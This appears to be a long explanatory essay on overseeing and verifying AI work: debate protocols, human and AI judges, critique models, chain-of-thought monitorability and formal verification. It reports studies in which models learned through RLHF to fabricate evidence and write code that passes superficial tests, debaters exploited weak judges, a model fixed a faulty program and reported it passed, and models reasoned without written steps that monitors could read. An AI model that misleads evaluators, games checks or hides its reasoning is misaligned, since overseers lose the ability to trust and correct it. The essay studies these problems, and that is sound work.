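An honest Alice needs a stable argument, in which small errors in Bob's estimates can't change the conclusion much. If an argument depends on a hundred claims all being true, Bob can put each at 99%, and the conclusion could still be certainly false. The protocol therefore rejects true conclusions for which Alice can find only unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested using Lean for mathematical claims and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

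The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. It shows that training should reward correct answers, but not that the judge will be right about any particular question. The amount of computation Bob needs also rises steeply with the number of claims in each round, and includes a factor of about a billion for ten claims.

The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, so its main theorem had an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are now among the paper's authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026, about a year after the original.

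### How many human answers this takes

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick one of its claims at random for further debate.

Suppose Alice says that most of the 90 papers on some subject support a conclusion, and lists 60 that do. If there is really no majority, at most 45 papers support it, so at least 15 of the 60 are false examples. Bob doesn't have to know which ones, because a random choice finds one with a probability of at least one in four, and ten independent choices find at least one with a probability of about 94%. If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the conclusion, a single false example would be enough to overturn it, and she loses when Bob points this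 out.

This protocol works for each individual question, not just on average. Alice's best strategy is always to be honest, and Bob's is always to follow the rules. But the chance of catching a lie falls with each level of the argument. If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each of five levels, a single debate catches a lying Alice only 1 time in 1,024. Raising this to 99% takes about 4,700 debates, each ending with one human answer. This is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion final claims in an argument that divides every claim into 99 others, five times over. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can reduce the number of answers by more than a constant factor.

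Li and colleagues assumed that the human answers are always right. If people instead made random mistakes 1% of the time, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of the 4,700 debates. A lying Alice might lose only about five more, a difference that would be hard to tell apart from chance. People would have to be wrong much less often than once in a thousand answers for the lie to be detectable. Asking several people each question would help, unless they all make the same mistake. People also have to judge correctly whether the smaller claims, if true, would establish the larger one.

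### Going back to one prover

Chen and colleagues doubt another assumption, that the two debaters are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. They showed that a single prover is enough when the conclusion would still hold if a small share of the human answers it depends on were wrong. Roughly speaking, the prover lists all these answers and proves that the conclusion follows from them, partly with the kind of cryptography used in short certificates. The verifier then checks a random sample of the answers by asking people. If the conclusion would hold with 1% of the answers wrong, a few hundred questions should be enough, however long the list is.

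Chen and colleagues begin with the example of an AI system that writes a long legal contract. They suggest that asking several people each question could make such tasks more robust, but this wouldn't help much with a contract that one bad clause can ruin. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions of dollars. Suppose the contract has 1,000 clauses and 100 people judge each one. Changing the majority verdict on one clause takes about 50 of the 100,000 answers, or 0.05%, so a verifier would have to sample thousands of answers. Asking one person about each clause would take only 1,000. Unless a second AI system can find the bad clause, someone still has to read the whole contract.

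## How well people judge the work of AI systems

Debate works only if people correctly answer the small questions that reach them. Most other plans for supervising AI systems depend on the broader assumption that people can judge work more easily than they can produce it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, stated this assumption explicitly in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He called it a very general principle and thought it also applied to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. If so, people could leave much of that research to AI systems and check the results.

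### Is judging easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, draws on everyday experience to support the assumption that checking work is easier than doing it. For instance, reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the researcher John Wentworth guesses that this belief explains most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI.

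Wentworth's best-known counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Christiano replied that a buyer doesn't need to judge every program. If someone delivers a program that stops only if arithmetic contains a contradiction, the buyer can reject it and ask for a simpler one. This works as long as bad work looks doubtful, but less well if the producer is trying to make bad work look good, because the buyer then has to be ready for anything the producer might choose.

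Wentworth also gives practical examples. A buyer can see at once that a keyboard types the right letters, but may need years to learn that it causes wrist pain. Someone who pays a contractor for software wants it to do its job and have no security holes, but specifying this precisely enough for formal verification can take as much work as writing the code. AI agents have since made the proofs much easier to produce, but people still have to choose the specification. Wentworth concludes that people can safely outsource whatever is easy to check, but that this leaves out much of what matters. Christiano accepts that some properties are hard to check, but thinks the ones that are easy to check still make a large difference to how safe AI will be.

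Christiano and Wentworth are mostly describing different tasks. Christiano's view fits a proof of an agreed formal statement, or an experiment that anyone can rerun. Wentworth's view fits advice whose results take years to appear, and code without a specification. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith makes a similar distinction within alignment research. He is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and hopes this work will help to automate the conceptual research that is harder to judge.

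Researchers usually measure how well people judge the harder kind of work by choosing questions they already know the answers to, and judges who lack the knowledge or time to work the answers out.

### Critiques written by AI

An AI system can make judging easier by pointing out possible faults. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to criticize summaries of short texts, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The critiques helped even when people had written the summaries to be misleading. But the models could often recognize a bad summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it, so their critiques left out some of what they could detect.

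In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did the same for code with a model called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them, so the researchers had examples with known faults. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, human raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in answers that people had rated as flawless, but it sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems.

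False alarms can take up much of a reader's time when real faults are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes to a program are faulty, and that a critic flags 80% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. It will flag 40 faulty changes and 95 sound ones. A person who reads only those 135 changes saves a lot of work, but about 70% of them are sound. The person also misses ten faulty changes among the 865 that the critic approved, which readers tend to check least carefully.

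Later work has confirmed that critics help but also invent faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still describes them as imperfect aids for this reason. AI reviewers of formal mathematics, such as those in Qiu's test, also make mistakes.

### Does a person improve on the model?

Critiques can help people, but the AI system might still do better without human involvement. In an encouraging 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic, people who could talk to an unreliable AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone.

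*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed those conversations. On factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that people who knew the answer gave it, and that the others copied the model. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but it doesn't involve judging the model's work, and it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. The evidence is indirect, because harder questions may have led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers.

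Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first guessed alone and then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. They knew the model was usually right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that it was right on exactly three of each person's four.

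| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 71% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Talking to the model helped people a lot, but they would have done better by always copying its answer. The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and people got 72 of those right. The overall figures imply that they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly.

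More generally, suppose that a model is right with probability a. People catch a share c of its errors and wrongly reject a share d of its correct answers. On questions with two possible answers, their combined accuracy is

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c.

People who review a model's answers improve its accuracy only if they correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. In the experiment, the model was right 75% of the time, and people caught 37.5% of its errors but rejected about 18% of its correct answers, so they lowered accuracy overall. Improving on a model gets harder as it becomes more accurate, because it makes fewer errors to catch and gives more correct answers that people can wrongly reject. If the model had been right 95% of the time and people had still caught 37.5% of its errors, they would have helped only by rejecting fewer than 2% of its correct answers.

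Some people judged the model well. In 40 of the 72 successes, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its responses. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had been wrong when the researchers first asked.

Recchia and colleagues also had half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. These participants did better on questions the model had got wrong. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference could have been chance. In a second study, people checked long answers from GPT-4 by looking things up online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

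The same pattern appears outside research on oversight. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI system, but when the AI system was better, people usually made its results worse. The review covered studies from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have since overtaken people on many more tasks.

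### Training on human approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those rated highly. A wrong answer that convinces the rater earns as much reward as a right one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's computer program, or its answer to a question about a long text, was correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

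Wen and colleagues had not told the models to deceive anyone. The trained models picked out or made up evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try. The programs also became harder to read. Training had removed the signs people used to spot bad work without correcting the work itself. The time limits made the judges' task harder than necessary, but people who check large amounts of AI output are usually short of time too.

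A model can also mislead people simply by becoming better at arguing. In many experiments, researchers assign a single adviser, often called a consultant, an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

Newer experiments show that AI judges are vulnerable to this too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes one in which training with a weaker AI judge made debaters more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. It also describes another 2026 study, in which training through debate reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary training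 on AI feedback. Wen's problem therefore remains, but adding a second model that gains from exposing false claims seems to reduce it.

### Debates in front of people

In the early debate experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues asked questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. With debate, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%.

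Genuine quotations gave the judges solid evidence about a text they hadn't read. People who judge a medical claim or a plan often have the relevant documents but can't understand them, and quotations alone won't solve that problem. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weaker AI judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who had to defend an assigned answer. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer directly.

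Carro and colleagues tested human judges in five experiments with 507 people. They prepared 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to accept false claims about how the US government regulated them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn.

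| Judges | Did the debaters have a hidden text? | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Khan and colleagues) | Yes | 60% | 88% |
| Weaker AI models (Khan and colleagues) | Yes | 48% | 76% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | No | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | No | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | No | 85% | 79% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people judge correctly, because participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while hearing a single adviser did not improve it. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing would give about 46 correct answers, so the final result is not clearly better than chance. The single-adviser group also started at 51%, which left it less room to improve. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs,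 but people who are right 58% of the time are still poor supervisors.

Combining people's answers by vote, with more weight given to confident people, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. People who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right more often, 75% of the time, but their judgments made up only 28% of the total.

The title of Carro's paper makes AI judges look worse than they were. Without any debate, the five commercial models answered between 84% and 93% of the questions correctly. The debates barely improved their accuracy, but they remained far more accurate than the people. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also found AI judges more accurate than people. They staged debates about Covid-19 for people with mainstream or sceptical views and for AI models told to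 imitate such people. The people were right 70.1% of the time and the models 78.5%.

The bigger worry about AI judges is that many of them may be alike. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6%. In panels of different models with varied personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. Adding more judges did not improve accuracy, which fits the experience with proof checkers that copied each other's faults.

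All these results depend on how much stronger the debaters are than the judge. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), using four games in which a weaker AI model tried to supervise a stronger one. They measured the gap in strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 91%. At that gap, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate, 14% in the party game Mafia, 10% in a game about finding hidden back doors in code and 9% in a war game. The rates fell further as the supervised model became stronger. The games were between AI models, so they don't measure how well people would do, but they give little reason to expect that a method that works today will keep working on its own as models get stronger.

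### Solutions written to be checked

Developers can also train a model to write answers that people find easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems with known answers.

They first rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer. Its accuracy improved, but its written solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when they judged them. The researchers then added a smaller model, the verifier, and repeated these steps:

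1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. Train the large model in a helpful role, with a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. Train it in a sneaky role too, with a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
4. Train the verifier again on the new solutions.

People gradually became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though only the small model had taken part in the training. This suggests that a simple program can sometimes replace a human reader. But people also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the same method had also made wrong answers more convincing. The helpful model gained only about half as much accuracy as the model rewarded only for correct answers.

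Clearer writing therefore came with lower accuracy, which developers who compete on accuracy may not accept. This may be why mathematicians found some of OpenAI's October papers unintelligible. An alternative is to rewrite the work afterwards, when something else guarantees correctness. Sernau's team could safely produce a readable version of the Riemann proof because Lean checked it. When an argument is only in ordinary prose, a model that rewrites it for clarity can introduce a mistake or hide one.

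### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the chain of thought can reveal far more misbehaviour than looking only at a model's actions and final outputs.

How much a reader learns from a model's written reasoning depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose a model recommends one of two building firms and its reasoning compares their prices. A reader who wants to know whether the recommendation is sensible can look up the prices, however the model reached its answer. But a reader who wants to know why the model chose that firm has to assume that it actually did so because of the prices.

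*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. It doesn't propose a measure of faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects what produced the answer. A chain of thought can therefore be a clear and complete argument and still wrongly explain how the model reached its answer.

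Coverage is becoming harder to rely on because models can do more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) predicted in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, that AI systems could become harder to oversee. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

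iFeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems estimated at about 6 minutes. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and colleagues, had found that the length of the tasks models can do this way doubled roughly every year. At that rate, going from 6 to 40 minutes would take about two years and nine months, though the two studies used different tasks.

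Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when their underlying ability to predict text improves, and after some changes to their internal design. Developers want better prediction for other reasons, so they can't easily avoid this. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Wang's team calls these abilities imperfect proxies for how much a reader can learn from the written reasoning, but expects that reasoning to become less informative as models improve.

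A model that can leave out steps doesn't always do so, and the mathematics tests don't measure how often it does in ordinary use. But a reader can no longer infer from a short chain of thought that the model did little thinking. If a model solves a 40-minute problem and writes three lines, the reader must work out the missing steps or trust them. Readers of published proofs have always filled such gaps, but they could usually ask the author, who could usually remember the reason.

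Some chains of thought run to tens of thousands of words. At 200 words a minute, reading 50,000 words takes more than four hours, so most people would ask another AI system for a summary. AISI still considers chains of thought useful, especially for detecting actions that a model could not plan without a lot of written reasoning.

### When AI checks AI

People who supervise AI systems at the leading companies already have far more output than they can read. AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister about this on November 30, 2026. According to Inc. Russia's account of the letter, each OpenAI researcher now manages almost six eight-hour days' worth of AI work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. Much of this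 evidence comes from the companies' own estimates.

Someone who now receives six days of AI work every day can check all of it only if checking takes at most a sixth as long as the work did, and at a sixth it would fill the whole day. At the start of the year, the same person received half a day of work each day, so they could have spent as long checking it as the AI system spent producing it and still had half the day left.

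The AISI letter warns that if AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them. Errors that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. This is more serious than a missed error in an ordinary program, because the next generation may also do the checking.

People who read only summaries check less than they seem to. A reader can check any sentence in a summary against the original, and links make this quick. But a summary can also mislead by leaving something out, and nobody can discover an omission by following links from the sentences that remain. For example, Shen's AI reviewer approved a formal theorem that omitted the words "two-dimensional", and someone who read only the reviewer's report would have had no reason to look further.

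People can still check some things directly even when AI systems do most of the reading. For a theorem or a verified program, they can read the formal statement or the specification, as they already do. For other work, they can closely study a random sample of what the AI reviewer approved. The sample will probably include some serious errors unless such errors are rare, but people also have to recognize them. If they notice only half of such errors, they need a sample about twice as large, and they will miss errors that are beyond their skill however large the sample is.

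For such errors, people can instead test the AI reviewer by planting faults in the work, as Schroter did with medical papers, and counting how many it finds. Whoever planted a fault already knows where it is, so they don't need the skill to find it. The count is a good guide to how well the reviewer finds real faults only if the planted ones resemble them, and faults that nobody has thought of are the hardest to plant.

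## Whether the behaviour of an AI system can be verified

When an AI system writes a proof in Lean, nobody has to trust the system, because Lean's kernel can check the proof. People also want to know that the system will never leak their data or help someone make a weapon, but that is a claim about the system's behaviour, which is much harder to check than a single output.

A proof is complete when the checker receives it, but an AI system's behaviour includes its responses to inputs nobody has sent yet. If a model reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, it can receive 10<sup>5,000</sup> different inputs. Whether a response does harm also depends on the world outside the computer. The same advice about mixing chemicals can be safe in a laboratory and dangerous in a kitchen. Mathematicians can usually agree on a formal statement, but people have no agreed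 definition of harm that a program could apply.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can always decide correctly, from the text of an arbitrary program, whether the function that program computes has a given property. This result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to every property that some computable functions have and others lack. These functions may have no value for some inputs, because a program may run forever instead of giving an output.

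For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will print the word "launch". Someone who wanted to know whether a program Q ever stops could write a new program that runs Q, hides everything Q prints, and then prints "launch". The new program prints "launch" only if Q stops, so the checker's answer would show whether Q stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve for every Q, so the checker can't exist. A similar argument works for every other property the theorem covers.

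The theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every program. A checker that sometimes rejects a harmless program can still be useful, as long as it never accepts a harmful one. People can also write programs to be easy to verify. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this point in the discussion of the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, writing that "we don't need to verify general software".

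Suppose that a neural network controls a robot that has two motors. A short program passes on the network's commands, except those that would run the motors in opposite directions. To prove that the robot never receives such a command, people need to study only the short program, however large or hard to understand the network is.

Rice's theorem also assumes that programs can run for any length of time on inputs of any length. A network that reads and writes a limited number of tokens always stops, so in principle people could test it on every input. The theorem doesn't rule out such a test, but with 10<sup>5,000</sup> inputs people could never finish it.

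### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argued that verification has a more general limit. He wanted mathematicians to study verifiers as they study proofs, and he classified verifiers by what they check, what they are and what properties they have. They include single mathematicians, the mathematical community, proof-checking programs, and people assisted by such programs. Others are hypothetical, such as a superintelligent AI system or an oracle that can solve problems no program can. A probabilistic verifier becomes more confident as it checks more parts of a proof. A self-verifier checks its own accuracy, but an error could make it wrongly report that it has none.

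His argument about AI goes roughly like this:

1. People can trust a proof only as much as they trust whatever verified it.
2. Something else has to verify that verifier, and so on without end. Confidence can keep rising, but it never reaches 100%.
3. Checking software is a special case of checking proofs, so the same limit applies to software.
4. An AI system can itself serve as a verifier. Since nobody can fully verify a verifier, nobody can fully verify an AI system.

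Yampolskiy concluded that advanced AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe". The first three steps show that complete certainty is impossible even for a pocket calculator, so the regress gives no reason to think that AI systems are harder to verify than anything else. As with proof checkers, more independent checks can make the remaining doubt very small. Yampolskiy accepts this at the end of the paper, where he expects probabilistic methods to provide as much assurance "as we are willing to pay for".

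He also claimed that the more capable an AI system is, the less people can predict, control or verify it. He compared this to the trade-off between position and momentum in quantum mechanics, but did not derive it. In support, he quoted Gerwin Klein, who helped verify seL4, as saying that nobody can verify the safety of a system whose behaviour is truly unexpected. This is too strong if the safety rule is simple. The developers of a chess program can prove that it never makes an illegal move, even if every move it makes surprises them.

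In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy went further, claiming that even if people could build a safe system, they could not prove it safe. Much of his support for this claim consists of other researchers' intuitions. Ben Goertzel, for instance, doubted that anyone could prove a system safe unless it needed an infeasible amount of computing power. He also thought a later change in physics might make the proof irrelevant. Neither doubt shows that such a proof is impossible, because the first is about computing power and the second is about whether the proof's assumptions match the world.

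More recently, Young reported in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of a system verifying itself are NP-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Unless P = NP, no method can solve every case of such a problem quickly. But programs routinely solve large individual cases, so this result is a reason to choose designs that are easy to verify.

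### The case for provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the fact that no AI system, whatever its goals or intelligence, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. They propose that AI systems should find useful algorithms and rewrite them as proof-carrying code, which is code that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. People would write the specification with help from AI, but AI would not be allowed to write the proof checker. Tamper-resistant hardware would run only code with a valid proof.

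They give the example of terrorists who want to use AI to release a virus. The design program would produce only designs provably safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones meant to spread the virus would operate without a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of this code would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They think networks learn far better than ordinary programs but have no special advantage once they have learned something, so other AI systems could turn what a trained network has learned into ordinary code. Nobody seems to have done this for anything like a modern language model. Their expectation that AI would soon write the proofs has been much more accurate, as the verification of xv6 shows.

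Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI. According to Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property can't be proved from the axioms, it must fail in some situation that fits them, and a powerful hostile system may find that situation.

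This argument works only if the axioms describe the machine and its surroundings completely. If they leave out the lock on a door, a break-in will be consistent with the axioms even though nobody can get in. Even when a proof exists, it may be too long for anyone to find. The lack of a proof is therefore a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that the system has a flaw.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a more flexible approach. Tegmark and Omohundro were among the seventeen authors, as were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guarantee has three parts, shown here for a self-driving car:

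| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings | How other cars, pedestrians and the weather may behave |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | Rules about collisions and lawful driving, ranked by importance |
| Verifier | Shows how well the system meets the specification, according to the world model | A proof that the car never breaks a rule, or that it does so with at most a certain probability |

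Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of making each part by how much safety they would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10. The levels in between include several kinds of testing, and level 9 requires a proved limit on the probability of failure. Level 10 also requires a proof that people can read and check. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8. They consider level 9 sufficient for a formal proof because people have to understand only the program that checks the proof.

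They admit that specifications become harder to write as systems become more general. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it and what happens next. Developers could use something easier to measure in place of harm, but once a system is trying to score well on that measure, a good score may no longer show that its advice is harmless.

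Another objection is that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that a plan is provably safe for n steps according to the model. Then it is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

Even a tiny risk at each step adds up, as with missed faults in a long proof, so guarantees are much more useful over short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system could shut down or switch to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again.

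They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI system, where nobody could audit it. The verifier's model also has to cover every plan the system might try, while an attacker needs to predict the effects of only one. Their better reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and their approach at least requires people to write those assumptions down.

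### Proofs about machines in the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed criticism of these proposals. Like Fetzer, Dickson argues that people can prove theorems about symbols but not about physical machines. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

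Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesis machine that provably never makes anything harmful. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect people, the verifier would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a proof, a buyer would have to confirm that their machine was the one the proof described, and someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to make the equivalent check.

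A commenter called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had mentioned machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, without simulating anyone's body. This is a fair defence of that example, but the guarantee would not cover a new virus missing from the list. Dickson's criticism also applies to Tegmark and Omohundro, who wanted proof that designs were safe for humans.

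Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as everything it implies is true. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. While the system is running, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a simpler backup controller if they differ. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still return the system to safety over the next few steps.

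This works well for machines that have a safe state to return to, such as a car, which can usually pull over. It works less well when the harm can't be undone, as when a password leaks. Cautious models can also make a machine less useful. If the model allows for any pedestrian jumping into the road at any moment, the car can be provably safe only by barely moving.

Specifying that a system will not harm anything else is especially hard. Another participant in the discussion with Omohundro pointed out that programmers can describe what their own program should do, but not everything it might damage. For example, a series of ordinary requests could trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover that server, including the bug. Omohundro said he was focusing on protecting software, cryptography and hardware from attacks by AI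 systems. This is easier to specify, but a hostile system might build its own equipment elsewhere, a problem Omohundro called "potentially huge".

Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel, who work on using formal methods for AI security, have also warned against relying on these methods too much. In *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (January 2026), they describe asking an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a sorting program that they had deliberately made faulty. The model corrected the program, ran its test on the corrected version, and reported that the program had passed. An AI system that writes proofs can similarly verify a simpler program instead of the one people want to use.

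RowHammer is an attack in which a program repeatedly accesses some parts of a memory chip until bits in neighbouring parts change. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't cover this attack. A specification could include the physics of the chip, but it would then be so long that reviewing it might be as hard as reviewing the code.

Dougherty and von Hippel still think the approach is promising, mainly because AI could help people work out and test what they want to specify. Dougherty had earlier renamed a newsletter about guaranteed safe AI to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, partly because the word "guarantee" did not suggest several imperfect layers of defence. Hatfield-Dodds also likes formal verification, but thinks many papers overstate what it can do (*Formal Verification is Overrated*, 2024).

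### Checking the question

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that machines should check answers while people check questions. For a theorem, Lean would check the proof and people would check the formal statement, as they did for that of the Riemann hypothesis. Miranda warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

Having a person check only the statement while software checks the proof saves a lot of work when the statement is much shorter than the proof. For the behaviour of an AI system, the statement may also be too long for a person to check. "Never harm the user" has only four words, but a formal version would need definitions of harm and causation and a model of the user's circumstances.

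Miranda thinks that people could in principle formalize most of what they care about, even love, using tools such as probability theory. Even if this is right, a formal definition of love might be thousands of pages long, and people who disagree about love would also disagree about the definition. Mathematicians rarely have such disagreements about definitions, although they have had one over Yang–Mills theory.

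### What people have proved about neural networks

Researchers have proved some theorems about neural networks directly. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied 45 small networks for warning pilots about possible collisions. Each had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 artificial neurons. They proved, for example, that whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. The theorem covers a continuous range of situations, which no finite number of tests could cover.

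Each of these neurons outputs zero if its total input is negative and otherwise outputs the total. The 300 neurons therefore have 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, possible combinations of "off" and "on". For each combination, the network reduces to a simple linear formula. The researchers' program ruled out huge numbers of combinations at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so such programs will probably always fail on some larger networks.

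Proofs of robustness for image-recognition networks usually cover a single image. They show that no change to that image below a certain size will alter the network's answer. A 2022 competition for verification programs included a network with 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns), but some of the problems for that network allowed only one pixel to change.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found a cheaper method for large networks in 2019. They add random noise to an image many times and let the network's answers vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets a share p of the votes, no change smaller than

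σ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p)

can alter the winner, where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the limit is about 1.16.

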